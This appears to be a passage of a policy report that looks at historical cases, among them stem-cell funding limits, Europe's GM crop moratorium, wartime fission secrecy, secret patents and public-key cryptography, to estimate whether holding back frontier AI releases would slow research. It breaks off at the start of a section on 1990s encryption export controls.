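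Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that the vague wording of the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research would add to the confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

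It is too early to look for the effect in publications. But the suspensions, like the earlier pause, lasted much longer than officials had planned, which matters to a laboratory deciding whether to keep its staff and wait.

### Stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them means destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing colonies of these cells, called lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, which made them much less useful for medicine. Private donors and state governments could still pay for any research, as long as laboratories kept it physically separate from federally funded work. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

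*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured what happened to American research by counting how many papers cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year up to 2007. Papers normally cite the discoveries they build on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on research.

To estimate what would have happened without the policy, the study used RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as the comparison field. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, researchers thought them similarly important, and American authors wrote a similar share of the early follow-on papers in each. The Bush policy did not apply to RNA interference, and laboratories could not easily switch from one field to the other.

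The calculation compares the American share of follow-on work in the two fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 follow-on papers written elsewhere in each field, Americans wrote 100 on RNA interference and 60 on stem cells. If the two ratios had been equal before the policy, the shortfall would be 40%. This method accounts for anything that affected American science as a whole, such as growing competition from Asia.

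| Period | US follow-on stem-cell research, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

The shortfall averaged 41% from 2002 to 2007. It was largest in 2003, when output was about 40% of the level expected from the comparison, and it shrank from 2004 onward even though the policy had not changed.

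The drop in 2001 is hard to attribute to Bush's policy, because he announced it in August and research takes roughly six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration held up grant proposals that NIH had already invited. Scientists may have left the field, or stayed out of it, because they expected an unfavorable policy. The policy did allow the first federal grants for this research, so it was a restriction mainly by comparison with what scientists had hoped for under President Clinton.

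#### Who recovered, and how

Leading universities recovered best. Output at the top 25 universities fell by about 33% on average but returned almost to the expected level after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. Interviews with researchers suggested that rich universities could replace federal money more easily. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, but it needed time to raise the money and build separate laboratories. State funding came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to fund projects, New Jersey, didn't do so until December 2005.

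Working with foreign scientists also helped. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards, and the shortfall was largest for papers with only American authors. An American with a partner in Britain, Israel or Singapore could contribute to experiments on new lines that the US government would not fund. This was a mild form of displacement, since part of the work moved abroad but the scientists mostly stayed.

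A recovery in yearly output doesn't make up for the earlier losses. If expected output had been the same every year, the shortfalls in the table would add up to almost three years of normal American research output. To close that gap, American scientists would have had to publish more than expected for a while, and the study found no sign of this by 2007.

#### Did the whole field slow down?

The effect on worldwide research matters more for a comparison with frontier AI than the effect on America's share, but the study is less clear about the worldwide effect. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant worldwide change in stem-cell research relative to RNA interference. Because their equation includes a separate term for the American shortfall, this estimate describes research outside the United States. It suggests that foreign scientists kept up their own pace but did not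 clearly add enough to replace the lost American research. If Americans would otherwise have done half of the follow-on work, a 41% shortfall would have cut the world total by about a fifth.

That is only a rough estimate. RNA interference grew from fewer than 1,000 citing papers in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004, so another field could grow quickly and still lag behind it. The finding of an American shortfall is more reliable because it depends more on who did the research than on how fast each field grew.

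Even the American result depends partly on which research is used for comparison. When Furman and colleagues used other kinds of stem-cell research as the comparison, the shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They give this test less weight because laboratories often used several kinds of stem cell and the policy could have affected all of them. Still, some of the later shortfall might reflect a wider decline in America's share of stem-cell research.

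Citation counts can also miss a shift to a different line of research. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto showed how to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and researchers did the same with human cells the next year. This let scientists pursue many of the same medical aims without embryos. A restriction can slow one line of research while scientists make progress toward the larger goal through another.

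### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations inherit the change. Scientists have repeatedly called for a moratorium on using it to make babies, but many would let laboratory research continue. Of the biological cases, this kind of moratorium is the most similar to a hold on releasing AI models.

The limits on editing human embryos have not stopped everyone. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had helped create twin girls from edited embryos, despite Chinese guidelines against it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 barred the drug regulator from considering trials that would implant edited embryos. Scientists there can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private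 money, as a team in Oregon did in 2017.

In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on making edited babies. The same year an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research into whether embryo editing could be made safe, and it reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Investors will therefore fund some research whose main use is prohibited, but nobody knows how much more they would fund if that use were legal.

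### How far the comparison with AI goes

Except in the case of genome editing, these restrictions applied to experiments or their funding. A release hold applies to neither, so the stem-cell shortfall is a poor estimate of a hold's effect. It is better evidence about the effect of a training pause or of limits on research inputs.

The stem-cell case is relevant if a hold on deployment cuts the developer's income. American stem-cell scientists lost funding they had counted on, and those at rich institutions replaced it within a few years while many others did not. A frontier AI developer would have far more to replace, since the $50 million that Harvard raised would be a tiny part of its budget. It would also have less time, because several generations of models can appear in three years.

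The biologists' work was also much easier for outsiders to observe than an AI company's internal research. The biologists applied for public grants and published their results, so officials could check many of the projects and economists could count the papers. The flu researchers' pause depended on a few laboratories that knew one another's work. Competing AI developers would find it harder to check whether the others were keeping such an agreement.

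Most of these biologists also didn't depend on selling what they discovered, so their moratoria provide little evidence about whether research slows when customers can't buy the result. Bans on selling genetically modified crops are a better test, because they can block sales while still allowing research.

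## Does keeping a product off the market slow research on it?

In October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops for sale, but scientists could still develop and test them. This is the closest historical parallel to a release hold. European research on the crops fell sharply, especially at the stages closest to market, while companies continued their research outside Europe. Studies of drugs and vaccines also find that companies do more research when they expect a bigger market, though the studies disagree widely about how much more. A large flaw in the parallel is that an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research, whereas a seed earns its developer nothing until somebody buys it.

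### Europe's moratorium on new crops

*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) reports that a GM crop needed 8 to 12 years of research and development before anyone could sell it. Scientists identified a useful gene, inserted it into a plant in the laboratory and grew the plant in small field trials, which supplied much of the safety data that regulators wanted. In the EU, a developer notified the country where it planned a trial and applied separately for permission to sell the crop.

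In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all approvals of GM products for sale until the EU had stricter rules on their safety, labelling and tracing through the food chain. Germany and Belgium joined them in 2001. People called the suspension a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. It lasted until 2004, and field trials remained legal throughout.

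The number of trials collapsed anyway. GMWatch (2002), a group that campaigns against GM crops, copied these figures from a database kept by Germany's Robert Koch Institute.

| Year the trial was due to start | Applications in the EU |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 245 |
| 1997 | 250 |
| 1998 | 251 |
| 1999 | 248 |
| 2000 | 145 |
| 2001 | 70 |
| 2002 | 49 |

The number of trials barely changed in 1999, probably because the ministers acted in June, after the spring planting. It then fell by 42% in 2000 and another 52% in 2001. A 2003 review by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, counted trials slightly differently but found a similar drop of 76% between 1998 and 2001. Lheureux, who led the review, and Menrad attribute the drop mainly to the moratorium.

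US field trials peaked at 1,141 in 2002, the same year European trials reached their low point, according to the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* (2008). The totals aren't comparable, because American regulators counted each year of a trial separately, but they were clearly moving in different directions.

The Joint Research Centre also asked companies and institutes whether they had cancelled any GM research projects in the previous four years. *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (Menrad, 2004) reports the answers.

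| Type of organisation | Respondents | Cancelled at least one project |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |
| All, including others | 165 | 38.8% |

Commercial organisations cancelled projects far more often than universities did, as one would expect if the closed market was the reason. But a large company with dozens of projects has more chances to cancel one than a university group with two. Developers also drop projects in ordinary times, and the survey had no American comparison group to show how often. The two most common reasons for cancelling were the regulatory situation and doubts about whether anyone would buy the products. Between 16% and 21% of all respondents gave each reason, or very roughly half of those who had cancelled something.

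Doubts about whether people would buy GM products would have deterred some research even without a moratorium. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) summarises surveys in which public support for GM food in the EU fell from 50% in 1996 to 39% in 1999. Opponents also wrecked a number of trial plots. The ministers were responding to the same public hostility, so it's hard to separate its effect from that of their decision, and the 76% is best treated as the two combined.

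Laboratory research seems to have declined less than field trials. Menrad describes a broad range of GM projects still under way in European laboratories in 2003. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch et al., 2024) found that some European countries still did laboratory research on biotech crops but, for political reasons, ran no field trials.

Menrad does see damage to basic science. Between 1995 and 2000, plant biotechnology was the only branch of European biotechnology to lose ground in scientific publications, and he attributes this to confusion about the law governing sales. The dates don't fit the moratorium well, since most of that period came before it. The disputes that led up to it may have had some effect, or plant scientists may have been losing out to medicine.

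### Why the effect built up slowly and then lasted

The ministers had presented the suspension as temporary, so a company that had already spent eight years on a crop had good reason to finish the work and wait. The easiest projects to give up were the ones it hadn't started. Those would have reached the market around 2010, so much of the loss would not be visible for a decade.

Companies returned when it seemed that sales might resume. Trial notifications rose from 56 in 2002 to 111 in 2007, according to the European Commission, although about 30 of the 111 came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004. Large companies submitted around 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007. The share from research institutes shrank, perhaps because they could not afford to complete the new paperwork or replace vandalised plots.

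The recovery didn't last, because the market hadn't reopened in practice. Companies complained to the European Commission that nobody had received permission to grow a new GM crop commercially since 1998, according to a Commission report on EU Monitor. Ichim found that the number of notifications began to fall again in 2010 and dropped by 89% in eight years, to about ten a year. The number was still low in 2025, when European authorities approved 27 trials, according to Ohne Gentechnik's *Focus on contamination risks*. Formally ending a restriction does little for research if developers still don't expect to sell anything.

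BASF, a German chemical company, gave up later than most companies. In January 2012 it announced that it would stop developing genetically modified crops meant only for European farmers and move the headquarters of its plant-science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It already had EU permission to grow one of those crops, a starch potato called Amflora. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations* reported that BASF attributed the decision to resistance from European consumers and politicians.

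The move was smaller than the announcement suggested. According to TechNewsLit, BASF transferred 123 jobs, mainly to Raleigh, and cut another 78, but kept its research laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. Its plant scientists had worked in North Carolina since 1998, and the company put a further $33 million into the site a month after the announcement (BASF, 2012). Four years later it was cutting back plant biotechnology in North America as well as Europe (BASF, 2016), and European politics can't easily explain the North American cuts.

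### Why the world lost less than Europe

During the moratorium, developers could still sell seed outside Europe, including in the larger maize and soybean markets of the Americas. Farmers worldwide planted 67.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2003 and 191.7 million in 2018, when the EU accounted for 0.06% of the total. A company selling in the Americas had little reason to keep running trials in Europe, because those trials mainly supported applications for European approval.

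Some of the European decline was therefore research moving elsewhere. The European Commission said in 2003 that large biotech companies had moved research, field trials and sales outside the EU (reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*). Small companies could not move so easily. Lheureux and Menrad expected them to stay out of the field even if the rules improved, so more of their research was probably lost.

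Europe's refusal to buy also affected research for other markets. In 2004, Monsanto, an American seed company, stopped trying to bring a herbicide-resistant wheat to market after importing countries opposed it, as did American wheat growers who feared losing their export customers. A ban in one region can deter work on a product everywhere if farmers or traders can't keep the banned version out of their exports.

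The economist Gregory Graff and colleagues traced the history of 558 GM innovations meant to improve the product itself, such as its nutrition or how it ripens. They found that the flow of these innovations levelled off around 1998 and then declined. One of the researchers, David Zilberman, linked the drop to Europe's halt and its influence on regulators in other countries (UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*). An industry body, the Council for Biotechnology Information, paid for part of the study.

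The timing gives some reason for doubt here too. By Menrad's figures, traits of this kind fell from about 30% of American field trials in 1995 to 17% in 2001, so the decline probably began before Europe closed its market. Lheureux and Menrad suspect that such crops were also hard to develop and expensive to keep separate from ordinary ones.

### How much research follows the market?

Economists have measured this most carefully for medicines. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a larger market can encourage research, but a good new drug also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby-boom generation, which drug companies did not cause. As that generation aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew.

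Acemoglu and Linn (2004) measured how much people of each age used each type of drug, held those habits fixed and calculated how population and income changes alone would have altered the market. When this potential market grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs appeared. Actual sales also grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales.

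Later estimates differ by a factor of about twelve. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) used newer data and found that a 1% larger expected market brings only 0.23% more new drugs. By its figures, one new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. This is believable because roughly half of that covers making and distributing the drug, and estimates of the cost of inventing one ran from $800 million to $1 billion. According to Healthcare Economist's *Innovation Pharmaceuticals* (2017), a study of Medicare Part D, the American programme that extended drug insurance for older people, put the response at about 2.8%.

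If a restriction permanently removed 30% of a drug's market, the lowest of these estimates would imply about 8% less innovation, a proportional effect 30% less, and the highest estimate 63% less. These numbers shouldn't be applied to AI, but the direction of the effect is well supported. For example, *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) found that a Chinese policy of wider insurance coverage in return for lower prices led to 0.56 more trials per disease per year.

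When American policies made vaccines more profitable, companies moved existing discoveries towards the market faster but did not detectably make more discoveries. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studied three such policies: a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, Medicare's decision to pay for flu vaccination, and a fund that protected some manufacturers from lawsuits. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold. But Finkelstein's earlier working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found no increase in preclinical trials or patents.

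When Europe restricted genetically modified crops, field trials fell much further than laboratory work. If AI developers behaved the same way, a ban on release would first slow the work of turning models into products, and would slow research on better training methods later, if at all.

Expected sales also affect research more than current sales do. Acemoglu and Linn concluded that drug research responds to changes in the market 10 to 20 years before they happen, because companies can predict that the population will age. Investors in AI could likewise react to a long hold on releases before developers had lost many sales.

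### A product that is useful before anyone buys it

Acemoglu and Linn's simplest model helps to show what changes when a product is useful to its maker. Companies in the model keep adding research on a type of drug until another dollar of it would bring in only a dollar. Yearly research spending is then

research = π − r/a

where π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, r is the interest rate and a is the rate of successful innovation that each dollar of research buys. If profit falls below r/a, research stops completely.

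An AI model can also save or earn its developer money inside the company. Adding the yearly value of that internal use, u, to the formula gives

research = π + u − r/a

A ban on sale removes π but leaves u. As an invented example, suppose π is 100, r/a is 10, and an AI model is worth another 50 a year to its own developer (u).

| Product | Sold everywhere | Barred for good from a fifth of its market | Barred for good everywhere |
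|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, with no use before sale | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| AI model, worth 50 a year internally | 140 | 120 | 40 |

A worldwide ban ends research on the seed but only reduces research on the AI model, in this case by 71%. A better model may also raise *a* by helping researchers get more from each dollar. Breeders learn from a crop they never sell, and may use that knowledge in the next one, but the crop can't help them do the research.

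The formula assumes that developers can always fund profitable research, which is doubtful for AI companies. BASF could fund its plant scientists from chemical sales while it waited for European approval, but some frontier developers need revenue from their models, or money from investors who expect that revenue, to pay for compute. A long ban could therefore slow them by more than the table suggests.

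It's also unclear how much of u would remain under a permanent ban. If a company uses its model only to build a better model, and can never sell that one either, the internal use has no commercial value. It keeps its value if the company can sell something the model helps make, such as software or a new drug. A rule that kept AI models off the market but let their developers sell what the models produced would leave much of the incentive for frontier research in place. Europe's seed companies had nothing else to sell if they couldn't sell the seed.

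## Does withholding publication slow a field?

A release hold also keeps knowledge from rivals, who can't test, distil or build on a model they can't access. Scientists and governments have withheld knowledge many times, and this has usually harmed the people who kept the secret differently from everyone else. Outsiders lost most when they depended on a few excellent results from elsewhere, and much less when they were already working on the same problem, because they tended to find the answer themselves within a few years. The people with the secret could usually continue their work, but they missed uses and improvements that outsiders would have found.

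### Fission, 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons, particles from atomic nuclei, could split uranium. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow and power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists to share dangerous results only with laboratories outside the dictatorships.

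*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard nearly succeeded. In March 1939 physicists at Columbia University, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, agreed to delay their papers on the neutrons that fission releases. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange the manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

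Joliot refused to join the pact. His team in Paris doubted that everyone would keep to it, and feared that publishing second would lose it funding for work on nuclear power. The team had also seen a mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the key finding. In April it published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Only the Paris and Columbia groups had been doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them might have delayed the British and German government programmes.

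Publication went on freely for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, although a few authors held papers back. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without government involvement. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. He was too late to stop two Berkeley physicists, who had not connected their work with fission, from publishing the first step towards making plutonium.

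### Did the silence mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Graphite was the most convenient candidate, provided it absorbed few enough neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured very low absorption, and a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. In January 1941, Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured much higher absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war.

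Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They used modern data to recalculate the wartime results in millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron.

| Material | Wartime figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Purest American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
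| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941), 4.9 (Fermi's group, 1942) | 3.2 |

Bothe was largely right about the graphite he could get, though wrong about carbon itself. The graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, so a reactor made from it would have had to be impractically large. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but thought nobody could make purer graphite in practice. American manufacturers made purer graphite that year, mainly because they found unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues also think Fermi's 1940 figure was so close to the true value only because of errors in his experiment.

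Publication might still have helped Germany a little. A figure of 3.0 would have matched the prediction that Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, had made in 1939, and Bothe might then have suspected his sample sooner. But Germany would still have lacked the coke, because supplies from America had stopped in January 1940 and German steelmakers needed all they could get. Keeping the graphite result secret therefore probably gained the Americans much less time than the older account implies.

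Secrecy also hindered communication within the German project. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's measurements directly. American scientists faced the same puzzle about missing boron in the same month as Bothe. Szilard could write about it to a physicist at National Carbon, the company that had measured the graphite's impurities, though the physicist wrongly dismissed his explanation. Hanle's finding reached the army, so the poor communication probably didn't change its decision.

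### What the Soviet Union worked out

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union start its own. It is unclear whether the letter alone made any difference, according to a review of a David Holloway history in The New York Review of Books.

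Moscow already had better evidence. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway recounts that in October 1941 a spy supplied a British report judging a bomb feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, seems to have suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a feasibility project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that the main laboratory had only 100 people in 1944. Stalin did not make the bomb an urgent priority until after Hiroshima.

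Soviet physicists had also made progress on their own. In unpublished work finished in 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium. They relied heavily on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should. Holloway thinks the Soviet project could have gone ahead without its spies, though more slowly.

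The bombing of Hiroshima revealed what was by then the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work. Much of the physics became public soon after. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes physicists who submitted a book on the subject to a publisher in early 1946. They maintained that any physicist could have worked out its contents from the official American account and the recent literature.

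### Secret patents

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, roughly one in every 25 filed. They covered radar, synthetic rubber and many other inventions with civilian uses. Under each order, the office withheld the patent and forbade the applicant to disclose the invention. It cancelled nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

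Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 6,353 secret applications that later became patents and excluded applications that came from the atomic bomb project. Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, and later patents would probably have cited these often anyway, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would hide the harm from secrecy. Gross instead used differences in how long applications could stay secret. Secrecy had a shared end date, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 only for months. He compared the secret patents from each year with other patents in the same field and year, and ran the same test on about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

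Long secrecy reduced later work on inventions whose owners had no war-research contracts. After adjusting for the trend among ordinary patents, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than secret patents from 1940. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The difference appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented one generation of later inventions without permanently reducing such work. Formal patent citations began only in 1947, so the effect in the early years is hard to measure, but Gross found a similar pattern in the spread of new technical words.

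Secrecy had no detectable effect for inventions by war contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and this may have kept enough people working on it. They also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not be the whole explanation.

Secrecy delayed sales as well. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

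Companies with a large share of their patent applications under secrecy became less likely to patent in those technologies until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without war contracts. Gross thinks these companies are more likely to have changed their research than to have switched to trade secrets, because if they had switched, large companies would have reacted most. Like Europe's seed developers, most of these companies probably had little internal use for an invention they couldn't sell.

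### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War is a better test of what outsiders lose, because it cut whole communities of scientists off from each other. Allied and German scientists stopped meeting, and the Allies continued to boycott scientists from the former enemy countries until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses entry stamps at Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive. One German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s.

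Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were evidently still willing to cite their enemies and probably didn't know about the newer work.

Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before the war with scientists who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on work from the other camp, while American biologists had depended more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The number of papers fell most among the most productive scientists. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who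 had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but the results held when the study allowed for separate trends in each camp and field, and when it left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. The study doesn't separate the effect of losing journals from that of losing conferences and foreign colleagues, so the 30% loss reflects near-isolation, not just missing papers.

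If a six-month hold on a leading AI model slowed a follower by 30%, the follower would lose just under two months. The real loss would probably be smaller, because followers could still study older models, read other developers' papers, and hire people who already knew the leader's methods.

### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. Public-key cryptography removes that need. In the best-known version, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to recover if they are large enough.

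Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography before anyone did so publicly. James Ellis had read a wartime Bell Telephone report on hiding speech on a phone line by having the listener add noise and later subtract it. He realised from it that secure communication didn't require a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encoding. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle with encryption, using look-up tables too large to build. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* gives the dates of their internal papers and the public ones.

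| Discovery | GCHQ paper | Public paper | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such a system is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | Over six years |
| Method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | Over three years |
| Method for agreeing on a shared key | August 1976 | November 1976 | Three months |

The last lead looks shorter than it was, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, announced the possibility of public-key cryptography and the method for sharing keys, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, published the method based on primes. GCHQ didn't disclose its work until 1997. Diffie accepts that both groups invented the idea, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Secrecy therefore delayed the public field by at most a few years at each step, even though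 the public inventors didn't know anyone had preceded them.

It is more debatable what the first inventors lost through secrecy. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its importance. Armies send keys down a chain of command, so the agency had little reason to consider how strangers could do business securely. It also missed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Schneier adds that the first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics had explained the technology.

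Schneier probably overstates the case. He writes that the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys, but Ellis recalls that the story began with the armed forces' trouble managing keys. The military device was also American, so its date is weak evidence about what GCHQ did. Still, Ellis left the search for a practical method to others because his number theory was weak, and almost four years passed before Cocks found one. The equivalent step in public took less than a year. GCHQ could only ask mathematicians it had cleared, and a larger group might well have found one sooner.

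American officials tried to slow the public researchers. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned that publishing such work might break export rules. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, then withdrew them after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. The field continued despite these efforts, and about a decade after the first public paper, Ellis described considerable academic activity and many competing schemes. By then thousands of people could read the basic methods, so the NSA could at most have kept back later refinements. The attempt to withhold the H5N1 papers similarly came after the main result was known.

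### AI laboratories publish less

AI developers have become more secretive since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. OpenAI omitted the model's size, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. In 2026 Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

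No one has yet measured how much withholding publication slows followers. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's o1, from late 2024. OpenAI explained little about how it had trained the model to reason and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Even so, the Chinese developer DeepSeek appears to have overtaken the preview version in about four months, based on Epoch AI's index, so secrecy about methods evidently did not delay it for long. But OpenAI had let everyone use the model and had announced that this kind of training worked, so DeepSeek knew the approach was worth pursuing. A developer that kept both the model and its results secret would probably delay followers for longer. A developer that announces it is holding back a release still reveals the most useful fact, that a stronger model exists.

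How much a follower loses when a method is withheld should also depend on its other resources. A laboratory with plenty of chips and similar experiments under way can probably rediscover the method within months, while one without enough chips may gain little even from a full explanation. Similarly, Germany could not have made pure graphite from a published number.

When leading developers keep their best methods from one another, they all spend time and compute rediscovering what a rival already knows. This could slow the frontier even if nothing changes inside any one company. Scientists on both sides of the First World War lost out in this way after 1914. Holding back a model's release probably adds only modestly to this loss, because developers already sell their models without explaining how they made them.

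## Do export controls slow development, and whose?

An export control limits what a country's companies can sell abroad, usually by requiring a licence, while sales at home continue. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. In 1999 it began regulating commercial satellite exports as weapons exports, and since October 2022 it has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. The encryption and satellite rules reduced American companies' sales and helped some foreign competitors, but there is little sign that either technology developed more slowly worldwide. The chip rules have left Chinese developers with much less compute than American developers, though the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones.

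### Finished products and inputs

Export controls on encryption software and satellites restricted sales of finished products. An American company that couldn't sell its product abroad kept its engineers and designs, and could go on improving the product for customers at home. A release hold leaves an AI developer in a similar position, but it usually prevents sales at home too, so it should cost more revenue than an export control, other things being equal.

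AI chips are a finished product for Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, but an input for Chinese AI developers. Export controls on chips can therefore provide evidence of how much a compute shortage slows research. They are poor evidence about the effects of a release hold, because a developer under a hold keeps all its chips.

US officials also came close to restricting models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models and created a worldwide licensing system for chips. Officials never enforced it, and a new rule in November 2026 deleted its export category for weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A separate order in June 2026 dealt with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the long-running controls concern chips.

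### Encryption in the 1990s

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker who knows the method can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

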